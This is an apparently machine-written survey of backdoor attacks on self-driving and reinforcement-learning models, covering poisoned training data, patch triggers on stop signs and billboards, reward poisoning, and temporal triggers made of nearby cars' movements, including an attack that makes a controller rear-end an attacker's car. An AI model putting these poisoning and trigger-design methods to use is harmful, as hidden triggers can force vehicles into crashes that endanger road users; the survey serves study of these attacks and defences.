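# Backdoor attacks on driving models: hidden visual and temporal triggers that force unsafe manoeuvres

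## How a driving model can carry a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns in training. It links a trigger, an input pattern that an attacker chose in advance, to an output that the attacker wants. In a driving model, that output is the target action, such as a sharp left turn or a failure to brake. When the trigger is absent, the model drives normally. Researchers have built such models since 2017, when an early experiment used a sticker on a stop sign as the trigger. Later triggers include everyday objects and the paths of nearby cars.

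### The stages of a driving system

A conventional self-driving system is a chain of separate programs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Perception turns the data into objects and lanes, and prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning picks a path for the ego vehicle (the one the system drives), and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A stage may pass on little of the information it receives. A perception module, for example, typically outputs only a box and a class label for each object. Errors in one stage can also affect later ones. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads the planner to choose a path that ends in a collision.

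An end-to-end system replaces several of these stages with one policy, a learned function from what the vehicle observes to what it does. In 1989, ALVINN fed a 30 by 32 pixel road image and a small laser range map into a network with 29 hidden units, which output how sharply to turn. Current systems are far larger and often still divided into parts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the term "end-to-end" to any system whose training optimises the whole mapping for a final driving action, trajectory or plan. UniAD, a well-known research model, meets that definition even though it has recognisable parts for perception, prediction and planning.

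The effect of a backdoor depends on where it sits in this chain. A backdoor in perception can make an object vanish from the planner's picture of the road, causing the planner to choose an unsafe manoeuvre. In an end-to-end policy, the trigger can directly affect the steering command. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned only a world model, a network that forecasts the next moments of the road scene. The downstream action module had learned from clean data, but it drove on when it should have yielded because it relied on a corrupted forecast. *BADControl* presents a backdoor in the last stage, the low-level controllers, that an outside signal such as a particular driving manoeuvre can trigger.

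### What the policy learns from

Two ways of training a policy matter for the later experiments, and each gives an attacker something different to alter.

In imitation learning, the policy copies a human expert. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, describe the training set as a list of pairs, (*s*₁, *a*₁), (*s*₂, *a*₂) and so on, where *s* is the sensor data at one moment and *a* is the expert's action. Training adjusts the policy until it reproduces *a* from *s*, without separately checking whether the recorded action was sensible. Anyone who can rewrite *a* for a few chosen values of *s* can therefore teach the policy a wrong response.

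Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that scores each action: progress towards the destination earns points and a crash loses them. Training looks for the policy π that maximises the expected total

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, T is the length of the drive, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Normally the policy gathers its own experience, usually in a simulator, and so meets the consequences of what it does.

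In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded drives and never gets to try an action and see what follows. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) exploits this limitation. In recordings that contain the trigger, the attack replaces the ego vehicle's action with the target action and changes the reward. If the altered data pair a sudden swerve with a high reward, the policy gets no new experience during training that could correct the association.

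### Backdoors and adversarial examples

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which also make a model fail on a chosen input. A backdoor requires the attacker to alter the model, whereas an adversarial example fools an unaltered model at run time. The CHAI attack, which UC Santa Cruz (2026) reported, is an adversarial attack that uses misleading text to push driving and drone models into unsafe decisions, without tampering with their training. Its inventors tested it on real driving photographs, in drone simulators and on a small robotic car in a university building.

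A backdoor attacker first has to corrupt the model through its training data and later has to show it the trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The extra work lets the attacker pick a convenient pattern and then train the model to be vulnerable to it, whereas someone looking for an adversarial example must find a pattern to which the finished model happens to be vulnerable.

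Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe a hybrid of the two called AdvTrojan, which works only when a poisoned model receives an input with a specially crafted disturbance.

### The attacker's double objective

A backdoored model has to do two things at once: drive well on clean inputs, and take the target action on triggered ones. Written as a training goal, this is a weighted sum of two losses:

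$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)}\,\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x),\,a\big)}_{\text{clean loss}}+(1-\alpha)\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(f_{\theta}(T(x)),\,a^{\dagger}\big)}_{\text{backdoor loss}}\Big]$$

Here f_θ is the model with adjustable weights θ, and θ* is the set of weights after training. A clean input is x, and its correct action is a. T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and a† is the target action. The penalty ℓ grows as the model's output moves away from the action it is compared with, and 𝔼 is an average over examples. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the clean loss counts relative to the backdoor loss. Shuai and colleagues use the same kind of sum for their world model, but their second term pairs the triggered input with a forecast of a clear road instead of an action.

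An attacker who runs the training can choose α. An attacker who can only insert altered examples into the data gets the same double objective without changing any code, because ordinary training averages the loss over all its examples. If the poisoning rate (the share of altered examples) is ρ, then α is 1 − ρ. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean loss has 99 times the weight of the backdoor loss, but the model can still learn the backdoor because the two losses hardly compete. They concern different inputs, a large network can fit both, and a trigger that always goes with the same action is easy to learn.

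### Ways in

A relatively modest way to plant a trigger is to alter the training data. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger and replaces the correct label with the target, from clean-label poisoning, in which the labels stay plausible, so a human checker has less to notice. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Driving models are exposed to poisoning through training data from outside the company. In *BadDreamer*, the attacker adds a small fraction of video sequences to the data a developer uses to fine-tune a world model, but cannot change the action labels or the software that runs in the car.

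A dishonest annotation supplier has more access to the training data. Developers routinely pay outside firms to label driving data. Chen and colleagues note that the public datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the company Scale AI, and that BDD100K relied on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The attacker they imagine works for such a supplier, has access to the full training set, and can insert triggers and change rewards, but knows nothing about the training algorithm and has no control over the training run. They understate how far this goes beyond ordinary labelling. The attack requires a supplier that can add new driving episodes and write the ego vehicle's steering and reward, which a firm that marks vehicles in recorded scenes would not ordinarily do.

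Outsourcing training gives a contractor or cloud service nearly full control over the model. The provider controls the training code, so it can set α directly, and it may also alter the network's structure, which Vassilev and colleagues list as an architectural backdoor. The customer's dataset can be clean, so inspecting it will not reveal the backdoor.

The remaining route is through a downloaded model. Few developers train a network from scratch, so an attacker can publish a pre-trained one, or tamper with one that somebody else published, and wait for others to build on it. The attacker usually can't control that later training, so the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning on the victim's clean data. Abbasi and colleagues cite BadEncoder, an attack in which a poisoned image encoder (the part of a network that condenses a picture into features) passed its backdoor on to the classifiers that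 users trained on top of it.

However the attacker plants the backdoor, they must still present the trigger to the car on the road. Chen and colleagues note that an outsider cannot normally write into a car's camera feed, so a patch trigger (a fixed visual pattern, often a small square) has to be a physical object, and a change in viewpoint, distance or light can stop it from working. For this reason, they use a trajectory trigger, which consists of the path that one or more other vehicles drive. It is one kind of temporal trigger, a pattern spread over several moments that cannot be recognised from any single frame or state.

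### Cases outside the laboratory

Web searches up to October 2026 turned up no backdoor in a deployed vehicle, only research demonstrations. The searches did not cover incident databases, so a poorly publicised case could exist. Headlines about how hackers could take over a self-driving taxi are based on VillainNet, a laboratory attack that Georgia Tech researchers developed.

Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) summarises an annual survey by the security company Upstream, which recorded 494 publicly reported cyber incidents in the automotive and mobility sector in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure. The article describes poisoned training data as a risk but gives no example of it. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. The cases they document are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's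 Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what strangers sent them. A developer that trains a driving model in-house, on data from its own vehicles, doesn't give strangers this access, but a model that draws on outside logs or downloaded networks is more exposed.

It is unclear how reassuring this is, because a dormant backdoor produces no symptoms, and after a crash an investigator could easily mistake a triggered failure for an ordinary model error.

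### How researchers score an attack

The main measure of a backdoor attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the target action, or its intended result, occurs. For a model that outputs labels, researchers count the outputs that match the target label. Steering angles and paths rarely match a target exactly, so researchers have to define what counts as a success. Shuai and colleagues, for instance, count a success at the action stage when the safe response was to slow, yield, stop or brake but the model chose to go straight on or accelerate.

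Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does with no trigger present, and the attacker wants it to match that of an unpoisoned model. Where the output is a path, the usual yardstick is displacement error, the distance in metres between the model's path and a reference path. Averaged over all time steps it is the ADE; taken at the end point alone it is the FDE:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert$$

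with p̂_t the model's position at step t and p_t the reference position. Some models propose several paths, and researchers then often report minADE, the error of the best one.

False activation occurs when the model performs the target action without the exact trigger. This is a nuisance for the attacker because a car that swerves for no visible reason may prompt an inspection. Chen and colleagues encountered the problem early. They had trained a policy to swerve when two cars overtook together, but it also swerved when only one did.

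In an invented example, a developer trains a policy on 50,000 clips. An attacker has altered 500 of them, a poisoning rate of 1%. The trigger is a yellow square on the back of a van, and the target action is to hold speed when the car should stop. The car should brake in every test clip.

| Test (all figures invented) | Model trained on clean data | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 clean clips: brakes in time | 400 | 400 |
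| ADE on the clean clips | 0.41 m | 0.42 m |
| 100 clips with the yellow square: holds speed | 1 | 97 |
| 100 clips with a yellow circle: holds speed | 0 | 12 |

The backdoored model passes every clean test. Its attack success rate is 97%, and its false activation rate on the yellow circles is 12%. Even a model without a backdoor fails once when the square appears, so only failures beyond that one can be attributed to the attack.

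The failure produces a large displacement error in the triggered clip but barely changes the average across all clips. Suppose the car in one triggered clip is travelling at 10 metres per second and should brake evenly to a halt in three seconds. If it holds its speed instead, it is about 1.7 metres too far forward after one second, 6.7 after two and 15 after three. The clip's final displacement error (FDE) is then 15 metres, and its average displacement error (ADE) is about 7.8. Adding this clip to the 400 clean ones raises the average ADE only from 0.42 to 0.44 metres, a change few engineers would investigate.

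All these invented scores come from an open-loop test, which compares a model's outputs with recorded data that stays the same whatever the model does. In a closed-loop test the model drives, in a simulator or on a track, and each action changes what it meets next. The effect of one bad steering command may then disappear a moment later, or the command may put the car somewhere it cannot recover from. An open-loop success rate of 97% could therefore overstate or understate how often the attack would cause a crash. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found only a few recent studies of attacks on driving models that looked past the model's own errors and examined effects on the whole vehicle, such as how often it crashes.

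## 2017 to 2022: square patches on signs and camera images

### A yellow square on a stop sign

The stop-sign experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested a sign detector on its own, not in a car. In the paper's scenario, a customer sends a network design and a dataset to an outside trainer and gets back the trained weights. The customer accepts the network only if it scores well enough on images the trainer has not seen, so a dishonest trainer's network must also pass this test.

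They began with handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as one of the triggers. They built 90 versions of this attack, each making the network classify one digit as another. In every version, the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error rate on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. Digits are an easy case because the pixel is always in the same place and that corner is dark in every clean image.

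Gu and his co-authors planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector built on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of a photograph that might contain an object and then labels each one. The training data were 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, with a box drawn around every sign. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of stop signs in these images, using the boxes to scale it to each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit".

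The backdoored detector labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Small pictures of a flower and a bomb worked slightly better as triggers, at 93.7% and 94.2%. The detector trained with the square averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the square and to 76.3% with the bomb, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

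Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A trigger learned from digitally pasted patches can therefore also work as a physical object, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often it will.

In their last experiment, a user downloads the US network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retrains the final layers on clean Swedish images.

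| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| The backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The backdoored US network, trigger response amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

Part of the backdoor survived. The trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored network's by 13.3, so the attack accounts for roughly 11 points. But the Swedish network uses different classes, which don't include "speed limit", so the attacker could make errors more common but could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract is for the amplified version in the last row. To build it, the attackers found neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights feeding them. That network was also more than four points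 less accurate than the honest one on clean signs, although a user would need an honest network for comparison to notice.

### A billboard that turned the wheel

A wrong label affects driving only if the rest of the car acts on it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, attacked a seven-layer network that directly steers a car in the Udacity driving simulator. The attack assumes access to the trained model but not to its training data.

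An arbitrary logo made a poor trigger without the original training data. In the researchers' tests on a face-recognition network, such a logo tended to affect many neurons slightly and none strongly, so teaching the network to react to it disturbed its normal behaviour. The researchers instead derived the trigger from the model by searching for a pattern that strongly excites a chosen internal neuron. They then used the model to generate substitute training inputs and retrained part of the network on these inputs, with and without the pattern.

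In the driving test, the pattern appeared on billboards beside the simulated road, and the target action was a slight turn to the right. The simulator expresses steering as a number from −1 to 1. On ordinary views, the model's squared error against the correct angle was 0.018, the same as before the attack. With a patterned billboard in sight, the error was 0.393, and the car drifted right until it left the track.

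This was a closed-loop test, so even slight turns could add up. Liu and colleagues present the result in snapshots and a video but don't report how many runs they did. Their experiment therefore shows that the attack can force a car off a simulated road, but not how reliably it does so.

### Teaching an action through rewards

In both of these attacks, the attacker could pair a triggered image with a wrong label. Reinforcement learning has no correct labels to replace, so the attacker has to use the rewards to teach the model to prefer the target action.

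Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, worked out how to do this on six Atari video games. Their trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top-left corner of the latest frame. The learning method they attacked reinforces an action according to its advantage:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after the agent takes action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent takes in that state.

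The attack forces the target action in half of the patched states, with a reward of 1, and some other action in the other half, with a reward of −1. Ignoring later rewards, V is then about 0, so the target action has an advantage of about 1 and every alternative has an advantage of about −1. If the attack instead forced the target action every time the patch appeared, always with a reward of 1, Q and V would both settle at 1 and the advantage would be zero. The agent would learn that patched screens bring high reward, but not that the target action is better than the others.

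Only an attacker who runs the training can force the agent's actions. A weaker attacker, who has tampered with the game but not the learner, changes only the screens and the rewards. After the agent chooses an action, this attacker sets the reward to 1 for the target action and −1 for any other. An untargeted version of the attack rewards random actions whenever the patch is present.

The targeted attacks needed 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million (0.025%), all with the same pattern. The agents then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch appeared. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the researchers kept the patch on screen until the agent lost a life. This took 24 states on average under the strong attack and 26 under the weak one, while an ordinary agent facing the same patch lasted 723 states. About 20 states pass between bounces, so the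 backdoored agent typically missed the first or second ball. With no patch on screen, the backdoored agent played about as well as the ordinary one.

Kiourti and colleagues mention random steering of a self-driving car as a possible effect, but they did not test any driving task. The games they used have only a few separate moves, whereas steering varies continuously, and they left continuous control to future work.

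### Poisoned recordings of lane driving

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applied the patch to offline reinforcement learning, including a driving task. The attacker can change only a published dataset, in which each record holds a state, an action and a reward. The attacker never sees the training or the simulator.

Simply lowering the reward on patched records would fail, because it tells the policy to avoid the recorded action without telling it which bad action to prefer. Looking for bad actions in the data doesn't help much either, since a reasonably competent driver usually produced the recordings. Gong and his co-authors instead trained a second policy on the same data to get the *lowest* possible return, meaning the lowest total reward over a drive. In the lane-driving task, such a policy should leave its lane as fast as it can. They then replaced a share of the clean records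 with poisoned ones:

$$(s,\;a,\;r)\;\longrightarrow\;(s+\delta,\;a_w,\;r_h)$$

where δ is the patch, a_w is the action that the bad policy would take in state s, and r_h is a reward higher than three quarters of those in the original data. They avoided larger rewards because many extreme values would look suspicious.

The driving task ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the car had to stay in its lane without hitting other vehicles. The policy saw images of 48 by 48 pixels. The trigger was a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the top-left corner, or 0.7% of the image, and the poisoning rate was 10%. Across nine learning algorithms, training on the poisoned data lowered returns by an average of only 0.7% when the trigger was absent.

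Showing the patch for 20 consecutive steps, in drives that lasted about 200, cut the return by 47.4% on average. Spreading roughly the same number of patched steps evenly through the drive cut it by 20.1%. Consecutive steps do more harm because a car can often recover from one bad command if the next few are good.

The 47.4% average overstates how much the patch harmed policies that could drive well. The best policy trained on clean data had a return of 440, and the deliberately bad one had −143. Without the patch, only three of the nine poisoned policies came close to the best one, with returns of 400, 419 and 420, and five scored below 50. One of those five drove badly even without the patch, but its drop from −16 to −135 counts as a 94% loss on the paper's scale and raises the average. With the patch, the three good policies fell to 207, 216 and 379. Two lost a little over a third of their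 performance and the third lost less than a tenth, for an average loss of about a quarter.

Return is also an indirect measure of danger. It combines poor lane-keeping and collisions in one number, so the averages do not distinguish between them.

Gong and colleagues then trained the poisoned policies on clean records for another tenth of the original training time. In the driving task, returns under the trigger recovered by 1.2% on average. Like the Swedish sign network, these policies kept much of what they had learned from the poisoned data, because clean data contains no examples with the patch that could correct their response to it.

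### Why a square is easy to learn

A small linear model shows why so few poisoned examples can be enough. Suppose that the steering command is

$$\hat{y}=w\,x+v\,p$$

where x is a feature of the road, such as how sharply the lane bends, and p is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is not. The feature x averages zero over the data, since left and right bends balance out. On clean examples the correct command is w₀x. The attacker picks a share e of the examples at random, adds the patch and sets the command to a fixed target a*.

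Training by least squares looks for the w and v that make the average squared error as small as possible. With σ² for the variance of x, that error is

$$L=(1-e)(w-w_0)^2\sigma^2+e\left[w^2\sigma^2+(v-a^*)^2\right]$$

The first term comes from the clean examples and the second from the poisoned ones. Setting the derivatives with respect to v and w to zero gives

$$v=a^*,\qquad w=(1-e)\,w_0$$

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the model learns the full target action, and its response to the road weakens by 5%. On a bend that calls for a steering command of 0.20, it outputs 0.19, an error few tests would detect.

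The solution for v does not depend on the poisoning rate. Clean examples all have p = 0, so only the poisoned examples determine v. A square that looks the same every time gives the network something close to this ideal p. In practice, a very low rate can still fail because training time is limited and a real network must first learn to detect the patch in the image.

The linear model pays for its backdoor in clean steering because it has to use the same w whether or not the patch is present. It also can't ignore the road when the patch appears. If a* is 0.60, the command on that same bend comes out as 0.79. A nonlinear network can avoid both problems. With the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, three simple units are enough:

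$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_0x-Mp)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w_0x-Mp)+a^*p$$

Here M is any number larger than the biggest normal steering command. Without the patch, the first two terms add up to exactly w₀x, so clean steering is unchanged. When the patch is present, both terms are zero and only a* remains.

Gu and colleagues describe the same idea as two networks side by side, where one classifies the sign, the other detects only the trigger, and a final layer chooses between their outputs. An outside trainer cannot add a second network to the customer's design, but training can find weights that imitate one. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in their detector, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only when the trigger was present. The lane-driving results also fit this idea. At 10% poisoning, the linear model would lose 10% of its response to the road, while the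 return of the poisoned policies fell by less than 1%, though the two quantities aren't strictly comparable. Real networks don't always separate the two jobs cleanly, as the weaker accuracy on clean speed-limit signs in 2017 shows.

### Getting the patch in front of the camera

The Atari and lane-driving attacks both write the patch into fixed pixels in the corner of the image. A roadside object can't stay in those pixels because it moves across the image as the car drives. Gong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a small sign on the road, but they did not test one, and its size and position in the image would change from frame to frame. A mark that stays in the corner would have to be on the lens or windscreen, or enter through the camera's data feed, and an attacker with that much access to a car has simpler ways to make it crash.

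A printed patch on a real object avoids this difficulty, but it has to keep working as the view and the light change. Cao and colleagues treat this as a basic requirement for any attack on driving models. The 2017 sign images reproduce these changes only in part. The pasted square was scaled with the sign, but it always faced the camera because the dataset did not record the sign's angle.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is for the sticker to work on the road. Assuming a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a note 7.6 centimetres wide is about 8 pixels wide in the image at 10 metres, 4 at 20 metres and 2 at 40 metres. Turning the sign 60 degrees away from the camera halves each figure. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 19 metres to stop if it brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, so the trigger would have to work when it is roughly four pixels wide.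 By then the detector may already have reported a stop sign for several frames, because the note was too small to matter from farther away, and a planner that stores earlier detections could still brake.

Lighting is just as much of a problem, because a yellow square has a different colour in the image at noon, at dusk and under headlights. In the linear model, a patch that registers at half strength (p = 0.5) produces only half of the target action. An attacker can compensate by training on many sizes, angles and brightness levels, but the trigger then covers a wider range of patterns, so ordinary yellow objects are more likely to activate it by accident. A larger patch, like the simulated billboard of 2018, is easier for the camera to detect but also easier for people to notice.

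Some researchers responded to these objections by replacing the printed square with ordinary objects that already belong on a road. In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) classed the patch in the Atari experiments as an "instant" trigger, because one state contains all of it. They looked instead for a trigger that spans multiple images and that an attacker could produce just by driving near the victim, without physical or wireless access to the victim's car.

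## 2020 to 2022: triggers in how nearby cars move

A driving policy has to track the speeds and positions of nearby cars, and anyone with a car can influence them. An attacker can therefore use traffic as the trigger and avoid the problems of a printed patch, which adds something to the camera image that would not appear in ordinary driving. However, the attacker has to find a pattern of movement that other drivers rarely produce by accident.

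### Two speeds and a gap

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) attacked a controller designed to prevent traffic jams. Cars on a ring road bunch up even when nothing blocks the way, because drivers react late to a small drop in speed ahead and then brake too hard. One automated car that drives smoothly can steady the traffic around the whole ring. The controller learned to do this by reinforcement learning in the traffic simulator SUMO, on a 230-metre ring with 21 vehicles. It observed only its own car and the one in front, and output an acceleration.

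The trigger was a narrow range of values for the automated car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. In what Wang and co-authors call an insurance attack, the driver in front wants to be hit from behind to claim compensation. The trigger speeds were about 4 metres per second for the automated car and 2 for the car in front, with a gap of about 2.4 metres. At these values, the controller was meant to make the automated car speed up slightly. The researchers retrained a finished controller on 80,000 genuine samples and 800 triggered ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%.

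In one test, the attacker's car slowed to 2.2 metres per second with the automated car 2.2 metres behind it. The automated car accelerated and hit the attacker's car a second later, whereas a controller without the backdoor braked hard and avoided the collision. The attack caused a crash in all 20 runs with different starting traffic. Even if the automated car had only held its speed, the cars would have collided after 1.2 seconds, because they were already closing at about 1.8 metres per second. The impact speed works out at roughly 9 kilometres per hour, enough to damage the cars but unlikely to injure anyone badly.

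A congestion attack on the same ring used a gap of about 12 metres and made the car brake for no reason, then accelerate again. Stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds later, and some cars came to a standstill.

The backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2 with no attacker present, against 469.2 for the clean one. Wang and co-authors chose trigger values within the normal range of traffic so that a search for outliers would miss them. But traffic can also reach such values by chance, and the car would then crash without an attacker. The similar rewards suggest that such crashes were rare in the simulator. However, the other simulated cars followed a smooth car-following formula, while human drivers in a queue brake more erratically. The paper gives no false activation rate.

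### An opponent who stands still

The *Stop-and-Go* trigger is complete in a single moment, so a policy without memory can respond to it. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) introduced the term "in-distribution" for triggers that an environment can produce without anyone editing the agent's input. In the main test, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava squares, and the trigger was a set of lava squares arranged in a cross or a T. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 with it.

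Yu and Liu later classed this as a trigger made of a sequence of actions, but the agent can see the whole cross in one observation. Ashcraft and Karra did note that their approach allows triggers that emerge when several agents interact.

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built a trigger of that kind in *BACKDOORL* for two-player games in which simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" race, block or wrestle each other. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time. The opponent could change what the victim observed only by moving or standing still, much as one driver changes what another car's camera records.

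Losing a game takes dozens of steps, while standing still takes only a few, so the victim has to keep playing badly after the trigger has gone. Wang, Javed and their co-authors first trained one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible. They then wrote a program that switched from the winning policy to the losing one when the trigger appeared, and recorded its games. They trained a single LSTM, a type of neural network with memory, to imitate the recordings. This spread the switch across the network's weights, where a customer could not spot it as easily as in a program.

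| Game | Victim wins, no trigger | Victim wins, trigger | Victim loses, no trigger | Victim loses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Race (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| Blocking | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The victim won less often in every game. In the humanoid race it also lost less often, because 69% of the triggered games ended in a tie instead of the intended defeat. The backdoor also hurt performance in Sumo, where an ordinary player won 35.5% of its games against another ordinary player.

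The attack needed a much higher poisoning rate than the 0.025% that Kiourti and colleagues had used for their patch. In the ant race, the victim won 44.2% of triggered games at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 26.0% at 40%. Standing still is probably a weaker cue than a patch that never occurs naturally, because opponents in ordinary games may also pause.

Further training on clean games raised the victim's win rate in the presence of the trigger by 7 to 15 percentage points in three games and lowered it by 5 points in the humanoid race. Continuing that training for more than twice as long again made almost no difference. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a later detection method, focused on this attack because it was the only effective one then known for competitive games.

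### How a network holds on to a trigger

A policy without memory computes its action from the current state alone. If the last moment of a trigger looks like ordinary traffic, the policy must respond to both in the same way, so it will either crash in ordinary traffic or ignore the trigger.

A recurrent network avoids this problem because it also receives its own internal state from the moment before. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the type that Yu and Liu used for driving, each memory value h changes according to

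$$h_t=(1-z_t)\,h_{t-1}+z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

where h̃_t is a new candidate value and z_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its previous memory. When z_t is close to 0, the old value survives; when it is close to 1, the new value replaces it. Driving well also requires such a memory, since a car that disappears behind a lorry for a second is still there.

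A small counter shows how this memory can recognise a sequence. Suppose a trigger has three stages, and c⁽ᵏ⁾_t is 1 if the conditions for stage k hold at time t and 0 otherwise. Three memory units can then follow the rule

$$g^{(k)}_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^{(k-1)}_{t-1}+c^{(k)}_t-1\big),\qquad g^{(0)}=1$$

Each unit switches on only if the previous stage was complete one step earlier and the unit's own conditions hold now. A car that makes the same three movements in the wrong order never activates the third unit. Once that unit reaches 1, the policy can start the target action even if the current state looks harmless. Training won't normally produce this exact counter, but it can produce weights that work in roughly the same way.

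The network must then keep the information for as long as the attack lasts. A network that overwrites 10% of a memory value at every step keeps only 35% of the original after ten steps, while one that overwrites 1% keeps 90%. But learning to preserve one detail that well takes a larger network or longer training, so Yu and Liu kept their triggers to at most ten steps.

Memory can also produce false activations. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), Yang, Iyer and colleagues trained an LSTM agent to head for a different destination on a grid after a trigger appeared. Other patterns sometimes activated or cancelled the hidden behaviour, mostly in environments quite unlike the training ones. The researchers suspected that this was caused by how an LSTM takes in and forgets information, but had not confirmed it.

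### Ordinary values in an unusual order

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a trigger as a set of conditions on successive states. They tested it on cloud computing, where a policy assigns each incoming job to one of ten machines. One of their simple illustrations is

$$d_1-d_2<20\;\;\text{and}\;\;d_3-d_2>10$$

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are three consecutive values. The sequence 200, 190, 205 meets both conditions, but the same numbers in reverse order do not. No single value reveals the trigger.

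Ordinary jobs would satisfy these loose conditions all the time, so the triggers in the experiments used narrower ranges over four to six jobs. One requires a value 90 to 100 higher than the previous value. If the values are job lengths, as seems likely from the numbers, ordinary jobs produce such a jump about once in 1,900 pairs. This keeps false activations rare, but a monitor that tracked the differences between successive jobs might detect the jump.

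After the trigger, the attack replaced the normal reward r, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − r for three to seven steps, so bad scheduling earned more than good scheduling. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of triggered cases on average, and the backdoored policies kept 97.8% of clean performance. An attack counted as successful if scheduling got worse, which is a weaker criterion than causing a crash.

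A trigger with a branch ("if A holds, then B must hold, otherwise C") took longer to learn than the others. Adding memory layers helped more than adding neurons.

Yu and colleagues put the trigger in the incoming jobs because an outside user can choose them and the policy has no control over them. The same is true of the movements of other cars on a road, and two members of the group applied the idea to driving in the same year.

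### A car that pulls in and out

The trigger in *Don't Watch Me* has two parts, which Yu and Liu write as

$$\tau=(\phi,\xi),\qquad \phi=\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_N,\qquad \xi=(a_1,\dots,a_{N-1})$$

The formula φ lists where the attacker's car must be relative to the ego vehicle, and how fast it must travel, at each of N steps. The symbol ∧ means "and"; the formula may also contain "or" and "if, then, otherwise". The list ξ gives the manoeuvres that take the attacker's car from one step to the next. Yu and Liu could have put everything in a formula, but a short list of manoeuvres would be easier for a human driver to follow.

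In one highway example, the attacker's car starts some way ahead of the ego vehicle, in the lane to the right. It pulls in front of the ego vehicle while speeding up, holds its course briefly, and then returns to the right-hand lane while slowing down. This would look like a driver who began to overtake and changed their mind. The same movements do not trigger the backdoor if the car starts too far ahead or in the wrong lane.

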